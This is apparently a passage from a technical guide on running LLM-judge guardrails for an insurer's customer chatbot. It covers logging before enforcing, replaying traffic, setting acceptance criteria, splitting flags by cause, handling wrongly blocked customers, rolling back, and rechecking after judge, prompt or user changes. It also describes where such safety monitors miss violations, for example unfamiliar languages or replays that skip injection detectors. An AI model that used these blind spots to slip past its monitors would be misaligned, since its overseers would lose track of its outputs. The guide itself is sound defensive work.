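By these estimates, customers sent about 1,000 violating messages during the trial, and all of them went through. Enforcement would have blocked about 900 of them, because the judge would have missed the other 100. It would also have blocked about 1,980 legitimate messages. Logging was clearly the better choice here, since the violations were insults typed to a piece of software.

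An operator shouldn't use log mode where a single missed violation could do serious or permanent harm, such as a reply that encourages suicide, a payment to the wrong account, or one customer's medical records appearing in another customer's chat, and she can't use it where the law requires her to block the content. The insurer should enforce its card rule from the first day, because log mode would send card numbers to the assistant and save extra copies of them. A dry run has also already shown most of what this check will do, since it is a rule.

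An operator who is replacing an existing guardrail can avoid most of the downside by enforcing the old version while logging the new one. Databricks lets her attach both to the same service. On input, she should give the logged version the lower rank so that it runs first, because it would never receive a message that the old version had already blocked.

The operator can also replay recorded traffic. ai-tool-guard's *Simulation and Dry-Run* documents a function that runs recorded tool calls through a new policy and lists the calls it would have blocked. A replay puts nobody at risk, but it can't measure live delays, and this function skips the rate limits, output filters and detectors for injected instructions. The documentation also compares two policies by counting how many calls each one denied. Two policies can each deny 50 calls and have none in common, so the operator should compare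 the lists of denied calls.

### Deciding to enforce

Databricks recommends logging first, refining the policy and then switching to enforcement, but it doesn't say how good the results should be. The insurer should write that down before it looks at them. Its criteria might be:

- fewer than 20 wrongly blocked messages a day
- at least half of the flags correct
- no missed threats in the random sample
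- a readable verdict on at least 99.9% of messages

The judge in the trial fails the first two. It would have wrongly blocked about 99 messages a day, and only 31% of its flags were correct. But suppose staff also sorted the 300 flags by what had caused them:

| Cause of the flag | Flags read | Correct | Violations caught in the trial | Wrong blocks per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apparent threat | 40 | 34 | 326 | 3 |
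| Plain insult | 60 | 48 | 461 | 6 |
| Sarcasm, quotations and angry complaints | 200 | 12 | 115 | 90 |

The first two groups contain 87% of the violations that the judge caught and only 9% of its mistakes. The insurer could enforce those two and leave the third in log mode while it works on the policy. Amazon's filters allow this because they have separate actions for each category. With a single judge that returns only "flagged" or "not flagged", the insurer would first have to split the policy into separate judges. That is a new configuration, and the insurer chose the split after seeing the results, so it should log the new judges for another week before enforcing any of them.

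Even a good trial can't show how customers will react to a block. Some will rephrase the message, some will resend it repeatedly, and some will give up. The insurer could therefore start by blocking only threats, then add insults a week or two later. The number of wrong blocks may also differ from the number of wrong flags in the log. A judge that reads the last ten turns may flag an innocent question because of an insult three messages earlier, so one insult can produce several flags.

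Customers need a way to contest a block. Databricks returns a short message that names the policy, which means little to somebody reporting a car accident. The insurer's application should replace it with a plain apology, a phone number and a button that sends the customer's message to a person. Each blocked response has a request ID in its header. If the application attaches the ID to the complaint, staff can find the judge's reasoning in the logs. The number of complaints will understate the false positive rate, because most customers who are wrongly blocked won't complain.

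The insurer should also decide beforehand when it will go back to log mode and who can order it, since this is hard to settle once something has gone wrong. A sensible limit might be 40 confirmed wrong blocks in a day. The insurer can switch back on Databricks by changing the mode, and on Amazon by pointing the application at the previous version. Somebody should try this once before the insurer needs it.

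### Changes that call for a new check

The results apply to one judge with one prompt, reading one population's messages.

| What changed | How the insurer finds out | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Judge model | Supplier's notice, or a scheduled run of the labelled set | Labelled set, then a short period in log mode |
| Judge's prompt, or the text it receives | Its own records, or a comparison with a saved copy | Labelled set, then a short period in log mode |
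| Threshold | Its own records | Error rates, recalculated from saved scores |
| Written policy | Its own decision | Labelling first, because some correct labels have changed |
| Users or their messages | New products, languages or channels, or a shift in the flag rate | Labels on a new sample of live messages |

A prompt that worked well can become unreliable when the judge model changes. In a worked example from Databricks, a coffee company writes a detailed prompt for a custom guardrail. The prompt is unreliable with two of OpenAI's small models, GPT-5 nano and GPT-5 mini, but works with another, GPT-5.4 mini, though the example gives no error rates. The company would have had the same trouble if it had started with GPT-5.4 mini and switched to a cheaper one.

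Some changes happen without the insurer editing anything, because Databricks writes the prompts for its built-in policies and chooses the default judge. Operators can read those prompts but not change them, so the insurer should save a copy and regularly compare it with the current version. The insurer should also recheck the output judge when the model behind the assistant changes, because the replies will be different.

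Changes in users are the hardest to notice. If the flag rate rises from 2.9% to 3.9%, the share of violations may have doubled, or the judge's false positive rate may have risen from 2% to 3%. Staff have to read some of the flagged messages to find out which. The flag rate can also stay steady when users change. If the insurer starts selling policies to Polish speakers and the judge doesn't recognise Polish insults, the judge will miss more violations while the flag rate stays about the same. Reading a hundred or so randomly chosen messages that the judge passed each month gives the insurer some chance of noticing these misses.
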